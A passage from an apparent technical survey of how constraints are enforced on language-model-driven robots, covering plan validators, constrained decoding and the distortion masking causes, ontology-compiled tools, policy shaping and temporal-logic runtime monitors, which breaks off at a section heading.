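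The results support this. The penalty increased the route's minimum distance from restricted zones by about 15%, but the violation rate was 11.8% with or without it. De Gasperis and colleagues explain that small changes in a route don't affect the violations that SHACL measures, and describe the benefit as greater geometric caution. They don't explain how an 11.8% violation rate fits with over 95% conformance. The two figures presumably count different things, but by either figure the rule is not a hard constraint.

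A small change would make the constraint hard. The software could remove every restricted area from the map before A* starts, so that no route can cross one. If no other route exists, A* would return failure and the robot would stay where it is. This still depends on the neural network recognising the restricted area.

The system also explains each violation and proposes the smallest change that would fix it. In the paper's example, a robot has entered a restricted zone at 1.28 metres per second, and the system recommends slowing to 0.5 metres per second. That may satisfy the constraint cited in the explanation, but the robot would still be inside a zone that another shape forbids it to enter. A planner might follow the recommendation and keep the robot moving through the zone. Before sending a suggested correction, the software should apply it to the copy of the scene and check every rule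 again.

### Plan validators and LLM-Modulo

Researchers in automated planning were checking plans by simulation long before language models wrote any. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give the standard definition. Let s₀ be the starting state, G the set of states that satisfy the goal, and γ a function that gives the next state, or is undefined if the action can't start. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_T, the states are

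sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The plan is valid if γ is defined at every step and the final state s_T belongs to G.

The best-known program for testing this is VAL. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL takes a PDDL domain, a problem and a plan, checks each action's preconditions, and then compares the final state with the goal. VIRF's procedure, as printed, doesn't make that last comparison, so it would pass an empty plan or one that turned on the shower instead of the washing machine. VAL would reject both if the goal was written correctly.

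VIRF has an advantage when a danger depends on inference. A PDDL author can make it a precondition of turning on a microwave that there is no metal inside. But the basic form of PDDL has no general way to conclude that a saucepan is metal because every saucepan is a pot and every pot is metal, which is the kind of inference an ontology is built for. The two checks combine easily, since both simulate the plan one action at a time. A robot could use the ontology to look for dangers in each state and a validator to test the preconditions and the goal.

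| Checker | Source of the rules | Tests the goal? | Response to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAL | A person writes them in PDDL | Yes | Reports an error |
| VIRF | Safety documents and hand-written axioms | No, in the printed procedure | Asks for a new plan and gives the reason |
| OntoGuard | Demonstrations and ConceptNet | No | Asks for a new action and gives the reason |
| SHACL navigation system | Hand-written shapes | No | Makes the route more expensive |

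A validator can itself contain mistakes. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) notes that VAL's code is hard to inspect because its rules for actions that overlap in time are complicated. This partly defeats the purpose of a validator, which should be simpler than the planner it checks. The paper presents a validator with a machine-checked proof that it matches a short written specification. None of the robot systems above has such a proof, although much of the risk in VIRF lies in the ordinary code that applies the effects of actions and reads the reasoner's output.

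*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design for pairing a language model with checkers. The model suggests a plan, and a set of critics examines it. Hard critics test correctness, for example with VAL, and all of them must approve the plan. Soft critics, which may be language models, judge qualities such as style and preference. A controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the cycle repeats. People help write the rules and clarify the task, but they don't take part in the exchanges between the model and the critics.

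The guarantee comes entirely from the hard critics. If no critic accepts a plan that breaks its rules, every plan the system returns obeys those rules, however poor the language model is. A poor model only reduces the number of plans returned. In experiments with GPT-4-era models, feedback from VAL raised the success rate to 82% on a standard block-stacking problem within 15 rounds, and to 70% on a delivery problem. When the researchers disguised the names in the block problem, success reached only about 10%, but every plan the system returned was still valid.

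Later results from Corrêa and colleagues cast doubt on the title's claim that language models can't plan. But the argument for hard critics never depended on that claim, and a better model just needs fewer rounds of the loop.

Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish several levels of feedback: "try again", one error, every error, or a suggested alternative. VIRF's results support giving more than a bare rejection. The more recent *Framing Goal-Directed Reasoning with Critique-Centric Refinement for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) describes a model trained to turn a critique into specific edits to its plan. With up to three rounds of revision, it succeeded on 80.0% to 98.3% of problems, depending on the domain. When revision fails, the safe default is for the robot to stop and report the last error. Another attempt might work, but it might also produce a bad plan that the rules fail to catch.

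VIRF fits the LLM-Modulo design closely. OntoGuard does too, except that it uses its learned orderings as hard critics when many of them should be soft. The navigation system doesn't fit, since its validator can't reject a route. In all three systems, approval means only that the plan passed the checks that were run. A plan that passes a rule about metal could still let the soup boil over. Kambhampati and colleagues compare this kind of approval to the "no objection" certificates that specialists give when they review a space mission plan, each from their own point of view.

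Rejecting bad plans also doesn't show that a task is impossible, so the robot may keep looking for a good plan when there isn't one. If the kitchen has no cup, a validator can reject every plan to fetch one, but each rejection rules out only that plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether language models recognise impossible tasks. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary language, ten of them impossible, and checked every answer against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration solved 78% of the possible tasks when it could write the whole plan in advance, but the systems recognised the impossible ones in fewer than 10% of episodes. Adding a language model as critic didn't help. The models included older and smaller ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current frontier models may do better.

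A conventional planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists. If someone asks for a cup and the generative model fails a few times to produce a valid plan, the robot could pass the task to a conventional planner. If the planner proves that the task is impossible, the robot could tell the person that there is no cup and offer a glass. The proof relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything missing from the scene description as absent, so the robot should look in the dishwasher before telling the person there is no cup.

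## Preventing violations while the model generates

The checks described so far reject a plan or action that breaks a rule after the model has produced it. A program can also remove invalid options before the model chooses one, by restricting which words a language model can produce next or which movements a robot policy can select. These methods can guarantee that no output breaks certain rules, however poor the model is, but they don't ensure that the output is what the person asked for, and sometimes they make that less likely.

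### Constrained decoding step by step

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. An ordinary program then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Constrained decoding adds a filter to this loop:

1. The program works out which tokens can come next while leaving at least one valid way to finish.
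2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. This filter is the mask.
3. It divides each remaining probability by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
4. It picks a token using the new probabilities and returns to step 1.

Suppose the kitchen robot's model has written "pick up", and the next name must be on the list of objects in the scene. For simplicity, each name here is a single token.

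| Next token | Model's probability | After the mask | After renormalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup_1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| glass_1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| glass_2 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| carton_1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The probability that survives the mask, here 0.20, is what Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call the feasible mass. If h is the text so far, p the model's probability and α(h) the feasible mass, each allowed token z gets the new probability

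q(z | h) = p(z | h) ÷ α(h)

Step 1 guarantees that the text is valid if generation reaches the end. At least one valid completion exists at the start, and the mask removes every token that would leave none. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns, which is why a mask gives a guarantee and an instruction in the prompt doesn't. If the program stops at a length limit, however, the plan may break off in the middle of a command.

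Real names complicate step 1 because they rarely line up with tokens. "glass_1" may take three tokens, and a single token may contain the end of a name and the bracket after it. If the scene also contains glass_12, a program that has read "glass_1" can't determine whether the name is complete. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) handles this by making the pattern include whatever ends the name, such as a closing bracket, so that no complete match can be the beginning of a longer one.

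### Which constraints fit a grammar

The mask usually comes from a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. A grammar can express some of the six kinds of ontological constraint in the kitchen better than others.

| Kind | Can a grammar enforce it? | What the grammar needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | The list of objects in the current scene |
| Class membership | Yes | A list of allowed objects for each action, such as containers for "fill" |
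| Disjointness | Yes, if the format has one slot for each object's material | A fixed list of materials |
| Number | Yes in simple cases | A record of what the gripper holds at each point in the plan |
| Allowed relation | Yes | A list of permitted pairs, worked out from the objects' sizes |
| Persistence | Only within the plan | New observations whenever something in the kitchen moves |

Grammars can handle long lists of allowed words. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) used closed vocabularies of 8,804 names for one task and 16,120 words for another, far more than any kitchen would need. Some lists, such as the objects that count as containers, depend on the axioms and have to come from a reasoner. The reasoner can produce them once, before the model starts writing. Calling it at every token would be far too slow, because VIRF's reasoner takes a second or two per check.

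Rules that depend on earlier actions are harder to enforce. A grammar can limit the gripper to one object by requiring a "put down" between any two "pick up" actions. But a fixed grammar that also tracked the location of every object in a kitchen would need a separate state for each possible arrangement. With 20 objects and five possible places for each, that is 5²⁰ states, or about 95 trillion.

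Li and colleagues avoid this by building the grammar as the text grows. Their system generates programs in a small scripting language, and its parser records which variables exist and their types. Where the program requires a piece of text, the parser fills the grammar's open slot with the variables and functions that can supply one. They name robotics as a use but tested the method on video game scripts. For a kitchen robot, the parser could update a record after each action, so that after "pick up glass_1" the grammar would exclude every other "pick up" until the plan put the glass down.

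That record describes what should happen if the plan works, so a mask can enforce persistence within the plan but not in the physical world. If the glass slips out of the gripper, the record still lists it as held, and the mask will permit "pour into glass_1".

Guaranteeing that a valid completion exists also becomes harder as the rules get more complex. If a valid plan has to end with a drink on the table, the program must check at every token whether some continuation still achieves that, which means solving the planning problem itself. It makes more sense to use the mask for names and argument types, and to leave preconditions and goals to a validator such as VAL.

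### How masking distorts the choice

A mask removes tokens that make a valid ending impossible, but it ignores how likely a valid ending is. Suppose the output can begin with A or B. The model gives A a probability of 90% and B 10%. After A, the model's own continuation is valid only 1% of the time, while after B it is always valid. If the model generated freely and a program kept only the valid outputs, the shares would be proportional to

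- A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

so A would begin 0.009 ÷ 0.109, or about 8%, of the valid outputs. With a mask, A begins 90% of them. Both tokens can lead to a valid ending, so the mask leaves the first choice alone. It then forces the text after A down a path that the model would have taken one time in a hundred. A program that always picks the most probable token would choose A every time.

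In the missing-cup example, let A be "pick up" and B be "decline", and suppose the model almost always follows "pick up" with the absent cup. Without the mask, the model would produce many invalid plans, but about 92% of its valid outputs would be refusals. With the mask, 90% of its outputs would be plans to pick up some other object. So a mask can suppress refusals even when the grammar permits them.

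*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case with strings of five binary digits. The grammar accepts 00000 and every string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that treats all strings as equally likely should produce 00000 one time in 17, but with a mask it does so half the time.

The distortion never causes a violation, but it makes the model's valid outputs appear in the wrong proportions. This may or may not make the outputs worse, and it would help if A happened to be the better choice.

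### Correcting the distortion

The exact correction is to multiply the model's probability for each token, at each step, by the chance that the model would produce a valid output after it, and then renormalise. For A and B, those chances are 0.01 and 1. Nobody knows them in advance, because they depend on every way the text could continue.

When only a few outputs are valid, the model can score each one in full. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) includes an exact correction by enumeration for finite grammars and some other simple kinds. Enumeration would suit a robot choosing its next action from a dozen objects and a refusal, but not a whole plan, since ten actions with 50 options each give nearly 100 quadrillion combinations.

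Other methods estimate the missing chances by sampling. The simplest, rejection sampling, draws complete outputs and discards the invalid ones (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025). This gives the right proportions, but in the example with A and B it would take about nine attempts for each valid output, and more if valid outputs were rarer. ASAp starts by assuming that every allowed token leads to a valid ending, then lowers the estimate each time a sample runs into an invalid one. *AdapTrack* (2025) goes back and chooses again, depending on how much probability the mask has just removed. After A, the mask would remove 99% of it, so the program would usually return to the first token.

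Özgü and colleagues propose SHIM, a correction that needs less computation. For each grammar, they have the model generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record which are valid. They then train a very small model to predict validity from the candidate token and the parser's current position in the grammar, and use its prediction as the correction factor during generation. SHIM only changes the probabilities of tokens that the mask already allows, so the guarantee still holds.

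On average, SHIM's output was four to five times closer to the correct distribution than plain masking's, as measured by KL divergence. SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. ASAp's output was also further from the correct distribution than plain masking's, perhaps because ASAp needs many samples before its estimates become useful.

Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on logical formulas and database queries, but a robot would pose two more problems. SHIM needs training for each grammar, and a robot's grammar changes with the list of objects. SHIM's predictions also don't depend on the request. The chance that "pick up" leads to a valid plan is high if someone asked for a glass and low if they asked for a cup, but SHIM would apply the same correction to both.

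These methods all restore the relative probabilities the model assigns to valid outputs, which helps only if those probabilities favor good outputs. If the model almost never declines an impossible request, perfectly corrected samples will rarely be refusals either.

Reddy and colleagues instead change the model's preferences by having it write an unconstrained draft first, then generate the final output with both the mask and the draft in place. In one example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and give only the answer in a fixed format. With the mask alone it answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, but with a draft it gave the correct answer, 14. On a set of school maths problems, drafting raised the share of a one-billion-parameter model's answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0%. The average over six models and four datasets rose from 32.9% to 43.5%, though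 the method requires generating more text. For the kitchen robot, a draft would give the model a chance to work out that there is no cup before it has to name an object to fit the format.

Tuccio and colleagues train the model to work within the grammar. The model generates several valid outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of it scores how probable each output is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Training then favours the outputs with the best combined score. Across three language tasks and models with one to eight billion parameters, this improved on plain masking by 9.8 points on average, with no extra work during generation. None of the tasks involved a robot, but the second score may be useful for robots because it should penalise substitutions, such as a plan to turn on the shower when the instruction was "turn on the washing machine",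 since nobody could reconstruct that instruction from the plan.

### When the valid output is the wrong one

In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) measured validity and correctness separately. Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks, including filling in forms, extracting data from a receipt and calling functions. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a robot's own computer. The table compares ordinary generation with generation using XGrammar, a masking tool.

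| Model | Valid format, no mask | Valid format, mask | Content score, no mask | Content score, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% | 100% | 0.871 | 0.943 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.771 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.6% | 100% | 0.777 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.9% | 100% | 0.929 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 14 tasks, 78.6% is 11 valid outputs, so each output changes the figure by about seven points. Still, the mask clearly helped, and it improved the content as well as the format. Two models had written prices from the receipt as text instead of numbers. The mask forced them to write numbers, which were correct.

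In the one remaining failure, the task required a web search followed by an email, but Qwen3-0.6B called only the search function. The mask did not change its score of 0.2 out of 1, because the format required at least one call and the model had made one.

Chavan concludes that masking can't repair this kind of error. This is partly because the format didn't require both calls, as a stricter one could have. But requiring a call doesn't ensure that its content is useful. On the same task, Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under the mask and got full marks, although the body of its email was just the numbers 1 to 5. A robot's format could require every plan to end with a report to the user, but the model could still write a useless report.

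In the study, XGrammar prepared each format in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while Outlines, another common tool, averaged between 2.0 and 4.9 seconds depending on the model and took 19.5 seconds in the worst case. Preparation time matters more for a robot than for an office program that can reuse one format for months, because the robot needs a new list of names whenever its scene changes.

#### The missing cup becomes a glass

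In the kitchen, the model had an 80% chance of naming an invented cup without the mask. With the mask, it had a 90% chance of picking up a glass and a 10% chance of picking up the juice carton. All of these masked plans pass the existence check. If the output format has no way to decline, the model has to name a listed object, so the mask always replaces an invented cup with a wrong object.

Models already make such substitutions without a mask, as HEAL showed with the shower and the missing washing machine. A strict format would also have blocked some of the correct answers in that test. Chakraborty and colleagues report that Gemini 2.0 Flash, when told to turn on a light in a scene with only a table, a cupboard and a plate, declined in an ordinary sentence. A mask that allowed only goals would have blocked that sentence. In another case the model returned an empty list of goals, which a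 mask would permit only if the format allowed empty lists.

The obvious fix is to add a "cannot do" action to the grammar, with a field for the missing object. That field has to accept names outside the scene list, because "cup" isn't on it. Given the distortion described above, the model may still not use this action.

A better approach is to find out what the task needs before applying the mask. The model could first list the required objects without the mask, and an ordinary program could compare them with the scene. If the list includes a cup and the kitchen has none, the robot can ask whether a glass would do. The mask then applies only to tasks that pass this comparison.

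The free list is useful because an invented object is evidence that something is wrong. Checking a finished plan reveals that the model tried to use a cup, whereas a mask discards that information. The program could recover some of it by recording the feasible mass whenever the model has to name an object. A value of 0.20 means that the model put 80% of its probability on names the mask blocks, and the robot could stop and ask. Harmless synonyms such as "bucket" for a pail would also lower the value, so a low value is better treated as a reason to look again than as proof of an error.

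### Tools compiled from an ontology

A system can make the model act through tools that check each request, instead of filtering its tokens. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that records a temperature. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, generate such tools from a rule base. Their system extracts chemical procedures from scientific papers and stores them in a graph, which can be added to only through the tools.

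The system works in two stages. First, a language model reads the rule base and writes the code for the tools. The formal axioms become hard constraints, which the code checks at every call. These constraints cover classes, the kinds of things a relation can connect, data types and the number of values allowed. Explanatory comments in the rule base become soft constraints, which go into the prompt as guidance. In the second stage, another model reads a paper and calls the tools. A tool rejects any call that breaks a hard constraint and returns an explanation.

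For example, a paper reported heating a mixture "at 120 C". The model called the temperature tool with the unit "C", which isn't in the ontology. The tool rejected the call and listed the permitted units, "degree Celsius" and "kelvin". The model tried again with "degree Celsius", and the tool added the temperature to the graph.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 30 papers about metal–organic polyhedra, which are cage-like molecules, and compared the results with 6,705 items annotated by people. The overall F1 score was 0.826. The table shows the scores by category, with and without feedback from the checks.

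| Category | F1, full system | F1, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of the procedure | 0.843 | 0.572 |
| Measurements that characterise the product | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| Building units of the molecule | 0.771 | 0.768 |
| Chemicals used | 0.736 | 0.724 |

The feedback made a large difference for the steps, which must be complete and in order, and almost none elsewhere. The system found only 58.2% of the chemicals, though every one it recorded was correct. Checking records as they are entered can stop wrong ones, but it cannot detect a chemical that the model left out.

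It isn't clear how much of the gain on steps came from the explanations, because the researchers removed the feedback by disabling the code that returned it, which also removed the checks for missing fields and bad units. VIRF's experiments tested rejection and explanation separately. Rejection alone made plans safe, while the explanation helped the planner finish the task.

Zhou and colleagues used one ontology and one collection of papers, and didn't test what happens when the ontology changes. Their scores measure agreement with the annotations, not how many axioms the finished graph breaks. Because a language model wrote the checks, a constraint is reliably enforced only if its code is correct, and a missing check would let the same violation through every time. A team that used this method for a robot should test each generated tool with calls that it must reject.

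In a kitchen, a "pick up" tool could look up the object in the latest scene description. Its advantage over a mask is that it checks a whole action against the current state of the room, including anything that has moved since the model began its plan. A rejected call also leaves a record that the model tried to pick up a cup.

But the error message has to be worded carefully. Listing the permitted values worked for "C" because "degree Celsius" means the same thing. If the robot's tool rejects "cup_1" and lists glass_1, glass_2 and carton_1, the model could easily substitute one of them. It would be better for the tool to report that there is no cup, and for the model to have another tool for asking the user.

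### Restricting a robot policy's movements

Learned policies that output movements have no object names to mask, but some assign a probability to each action in a fixed set. In *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, Yüksel and Aksaray (2026) adjust those probabilities so that the robot obeys a rule that isn't built into the policy. They write the rules in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with deadlines and measured quantities. One rule requires the robot to reach the charger within 150 steps, stay there for ten steps, and never enter the bedroom.

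At each step the robot can move 20 centimetres forwards or backwards, or turn by 6 or 30 degrees. The method then does the following:

1. The policy gives a probability to each action.
2. For each action, a program simulates taking it and then handing control to a backup policy, whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule.
3. The action scores J = 1 if the simulated run satisfies the rule, and J = 0 if it doesn't.
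4. The program finds the new probabilities π that are closest to the policy's original probabilities p, on the condition that the expected value of J is at least a threshold δ.

It measures closeness by KL divergence, the sum over all actions of π × log(π ÷ p). The simulation in step 2 allows the method to handle deadlines. For example, turning away from the charger breaks no rule by itself, but late in the 150 steps it may leave the robot too little time to get there.

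#### Hard or probabilistic

The answer depends on δ. Suppose the policy puts half its probability on actions that score 1 and half on actions that score 0. With δ = 1, the closest solution removes every action that scores 0 and renormalises the rest, exactly as in constrained decoding. The robot can't choose a forbidden action, so the constraint is hard. With δ = 0.9, the closest solution leaves 10% of the probability on forbidden actions. If the robot faced 20 such choices, its chance of avoiding a forbidden action every time would be

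0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

That is a probabilistic constraint, and a weak one. Yüksel and Aksaray set δ to 1 in their algorithm and experiments.

The robot will provably satisfy the rule if the backup policy can satisfy it from the starting position and the simulation matches the robot's real movements exactly. A physical robot will break the second assumption whenever a wheel slips, so outside the simulation the constraint is only as reliable as the simulation itself. If an error leaves no action that scores 1, the program switches to the backup policy, which may fail. The method also assumes that nothing in the building moves and that the robot has a map of every area the rule mentions.

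There is little margin for such errors, because an action scores 1 even if the backup policy would reach the charger only on the last permitted step. The robot can therefore continue its task until it has no time to spare. Requiring the simulated run to finish with some time left would be an easy improvement, though it would block more actions.

The researchers tested three policies in a simulated house. The instruction was to find a laptop, and the rule was to visit three areas within 180 steps while avoiding two others. Each figure is the percentage of 200 runs in which the robot found the laptop, with two backup policies.

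| Policy | No rule enforced | Rule enforced, first backup | Rule enforced, second backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5 | 71.5 | 59.0 |
| PoliFormer | 100.0 | 97.5 | 85.0 |
| FLaRe | 100.0 | 99.0 | 95.5 |

The robot satisfied the rule in every run with the method and in none without it. The failures without it are unsurprising, since the policies had no instruction to visit the three areas. The drop in completed tasks is more informative, and it depends heavily on the backup policy. An action scores 0 if this backup would fail after it, even if another controller would have succeeded, so a cautious or clumsy backup blocks acceptable actions. SPOC's task completion fell the most, probably because it was trained only to imitate good routes and performs poorly when the rule forces it off them.

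In another test, the researchers put one alarm clock in the bedroom and one in the bathroom and asked the robot to find one. Without a rule, it went to the bedroom. When a rule put the bedroom off limits, it charged its battery, then found the clock in the bathroom. The substitution was harmless because either clock would do. If the person had wanted the bedroom clock, the robot would have obeyed the rule and brought the wrong one.

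### Building the constraints into the model

Training can make violations rarer without any filter during generation. In *SHACL-Guided Small Language Models for RDF Knowledge Graph Population*, Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues trained 16 small models to turn encyclopedia text into graphs. Each model was trained with a SHACL shape for one kind of thing, such as cities or films. The shape lists the relations that a graph may contain and what each may point to. It also determined which examples went into the training data, about 1,000 for each model.

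Fifteen of the models always produced graphs with valid syntax, and the other did so 98% of the time. The share of graphs with exactly the relations expected for the text ranged from 57% for films to 100% for cities. On shorter texts from a different source, the share ranged from 9% for politicians to 90% for cities. These percentages aren't violation rates, because a missing relation doesn't necessarily break the shape. But they show that what a model learns from one kind of text may not carry over to another, which is a concern for a robot that moves to a new home.

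In a detailed study of the models for people, the most common error in relations between two things was inventing a fact. One text described Yousef Haikal as a former mayor of Jaffa, and the model added Jaffa as his place of death. The shape only requires a place of death to be a place, so the invented fact satisfies it. Ringwald and colleagues report that their models never invented subjects or relations, but a false statement can still consist entirely of valid parts. Their shapes also didn't limit how many values a relation could have, so the results don't show whether a model could learn that a gripper holds only one object.

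Training alone can't guarantee that a model's next output will obey a hard constraint, even if the previous 10,000 did, so the system also needs a mask or a checker. Training still helps because it reduces how much a mask distorts the output and how many outputs a checker rejects.

An output layer can give a real guarantee. This is a fixed calculation at the end of a neural network that converts its raw scores into values that obey a rule, whatever the scores were. Three examples cover much of what a robot would need:

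- **Subclasses.** A vision model gives "cup" a score of 0.8 and "container" 0.6, and the robot accepts any label above 0.7. It would then accept a cup that isn't a container. A layer that replaces the container score with the larger of the two makes this impossible.
- **Disjoint classes.** A layer that always returns the single most probable material can't label a pot as both metal and plastic.
- **Limits on movement.** A layer that replaces any joint angle beyond the permitted range with the nearest permitted angle can't send the arm past its limit.

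These guarantees follow from the arithmetic, so they hold for every input, however badly the training went. They cover only rules that someone can express as a calculation on the network's outputs, and they don't ensure that the outputs are true. If the model mistakes a picture of a cup on the wall for a real cup, the first layer will also label it a container.

The layer for disjoint classes can make a later check less useful. VIRF caught the plate listed as both plastic and metallic because the two materials conflicted, but a vision model with this layer would list only one. If it scored a bowl 0.51 for ceramic and 0.49 for steel, it would report ceramic, and the robot could start the microwave with a steel bowl inside. To avoid this, the layer should output the raw scores along with its answer, and the robot should treat the material as unknown whenever the scores are close and a hard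 constraint depends on the material.

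## Detecting violations while the robot acts

A plan that passes every check can still lead to a violation, because the checks rely on a scene description that the robot made before it moved, and the scene can change while it acts. Suppose the reasoner has approved a plan to slice a tomato. While the robot carries the knife to the chopping board, a child runs into the kitchen, or the knife slips in the gripper and the blade turns outwards.

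When a learned policy controls a robot, there is no plan to check. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, Agarwal (2026) ran π0.5, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, on simulated tasks with an unrelated object, usually moving, near the arm. The policy completed 62.93% of the episodes and disturbed the object in 65.62%. Each call to the policy produced ten commands, so at 20 commands per second the robot moved for half a second before a new image could affect its actions.

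Both problems call for a runtime monitor, a program that compares what the robot is doing with a rule during execution.

### Scoring a rule about knives

Take the rule that while the robot holds a knife, every person stays at least 0.5 m away. In signal temporal logic (STL), which Yüksel and Aksaray used for their charger rule, this is

□ (holding_knife → d ≥ 0.5)

where □ means "always" and d is the distance in metres from the robot, including the knife, to the nearest person.

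STL can also give a rule a robustness score, which measures how far the robot is from breaking the rule or how badly it has broken it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) set out the calculation in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*. Each measured condition has a margin, here d − 0.5. The score for an "always" rule is the lowest margin over time, because one bad moment breaks the rule, and the score for an "eventually" rule is the highest, because one good moment satisfies it.

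Suppose the robot is holding the knife and takes four readings as it approaches someone.

| Distance (m) | Margin (m) | Lowest margin so far (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The score is −0.05 m, so the robot has broken the rule by five centimetres. The violation would not show in an average, because the mean margin is 0.15 m.

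The monitor can report a violation before the task ends. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can do this at the first bad reading and can also give the range in which the final score must lie. After the third reading, that range runs from −0.50 m, if the robot ends up touching the person, to 0.05 m. After the fourth, the upper end is −0.05 m, so the final score will be negative whatever the robot does later.

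On a laptop, the calculation took less than five microseconds per reading in most of the program's modes, even for rules that covered 1,000 readings. Calculating the range was much slower, at up to 2.7 milliseconds, but that is still fast enough for a robot that sends 20 commands a second.

A monitor can also work without named objects or distances. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies the same method to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent what a camera sees. In one example the margins are 0.082, 0.035, 0.006 and −0.019, so the score for "always" is the lowest of them, −0.019. Using embeddings suits a policy that outputs only movements, but the score is harder to use. An engineer can see from a margin of −0.05 m that the robot needed 5 cm more room, but can't convert an embedding score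 of −0.019 into a distance.

### When the alarm has to sound

An alarm at 0.5 m comes too late for a moving robot. Suppose the robot approaches at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². Its stopping distance is

1 × 0.2 + 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 m

To stop 0.5 m from a person who is standing still, the robot has to react when it is 0.95 m away. The first reading in the table, 0.90 m, was 0.40 m above the minimum distance, but the violation was already unavoidable because the robot would have stopped at 0.45 m even if it had reacted at once.

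The monitor therefore needs an alarm rule that includes the stopping distance. If v is the robot's speed towards the person, the rule is

d − 0.5 − 0.2v − v² ÷ 4 ≥ 0

At 0.90 m and 1 m/s, the left side is −0.05, which correctly predicts a 5 cm violation. The table shows how much room the robot needs at other speeds, and when the person is walking towards it.

| Robot's speed | React at, if the person stands still | React at, if the person approaches at 1 m/s |
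|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.95 m | 1.65 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.66 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.57 m | 0.89 m |

Distance-sensor error and slow perception both add to these figures. The object detector in Agarwal's system takes about 0.46 s, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel another 46 cm if it had to wait for the detector before each reaction.

The last column covers only the time until the robot stops. If the person keeps walking, they will break the 0.5 m rule even though the robot is stationary. No braking distance can prevent this, so the robot must also be able to move the knife away.

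### Rules that a monitor can and can't decide

A monitor can check only what has happened so far, which limits the rules it can decide. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives Alpern and Schneider's standard definitions. A safety property is one that a finite stretch of behaviour can refute. A liveness property is one that can still be satisfied after any finite stretch of behaviour. "Never" rules are usually safety properties, and "eventually" rules without a deadline are usually liveness properties.

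| Rule | Can a monitor refute it? | Can a monitor confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never hold a knife within 0.5 m of a person | Yes, at the first violation | No, while the robot is still running |
| Eventually wash the knife | No, the robot may still do it | Yes, once the knife is clean |
| Wash the knife within ten minutes | Yes, at the deadline | Yes, once the knife is clean |
| Don't cut until the knife is clean, and do clean it | Yes, if the robot cuts first | Yes, once the knife is clean |
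| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

*Monitoring Data Minimisation* (2018) uses a rule like the last one as an example of a property that no finite observation can settle. An unanswered request may still get an answer, and a robot that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one. An "eventually" rule for a robot should therefore include a deadline, because a robot violates "answer every request within 30 seconds" as soon as a request has gone unanswered for that long.

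Rules about the past are easier still to check, because a monitor can evaluate them from recorded history without predicting anything. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) uses only rules of this kind for that reason. A rule about the past would also fix VIRF's knife rule, which doesn't account for washing. The corrected rule is that whenever the robot cuts vegetables, it must have washed the knife since the knife last touched raw meat.

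A monitor needs a third verdict, besides "true" and "false", for rules that are still undecided. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, writes it as "?". Some logics divide the undecided verdict further. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes one in which a monitor reports "presumably true" while a "never" rule remains unbroken. This verdict is convenient on a display, as long as no other program treats it as proof that the rest of the task will be safe.

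Bollig also proves that a definite verdict never changes, however long the monitor runs. A monitor for "never hold a knife near a person" therefore reports "false" forever after one violation. To detect a second violation, the robot has to restart the monitor or apply the rule to a moving window, such as the last ten seconds.

### When a person is out of sight

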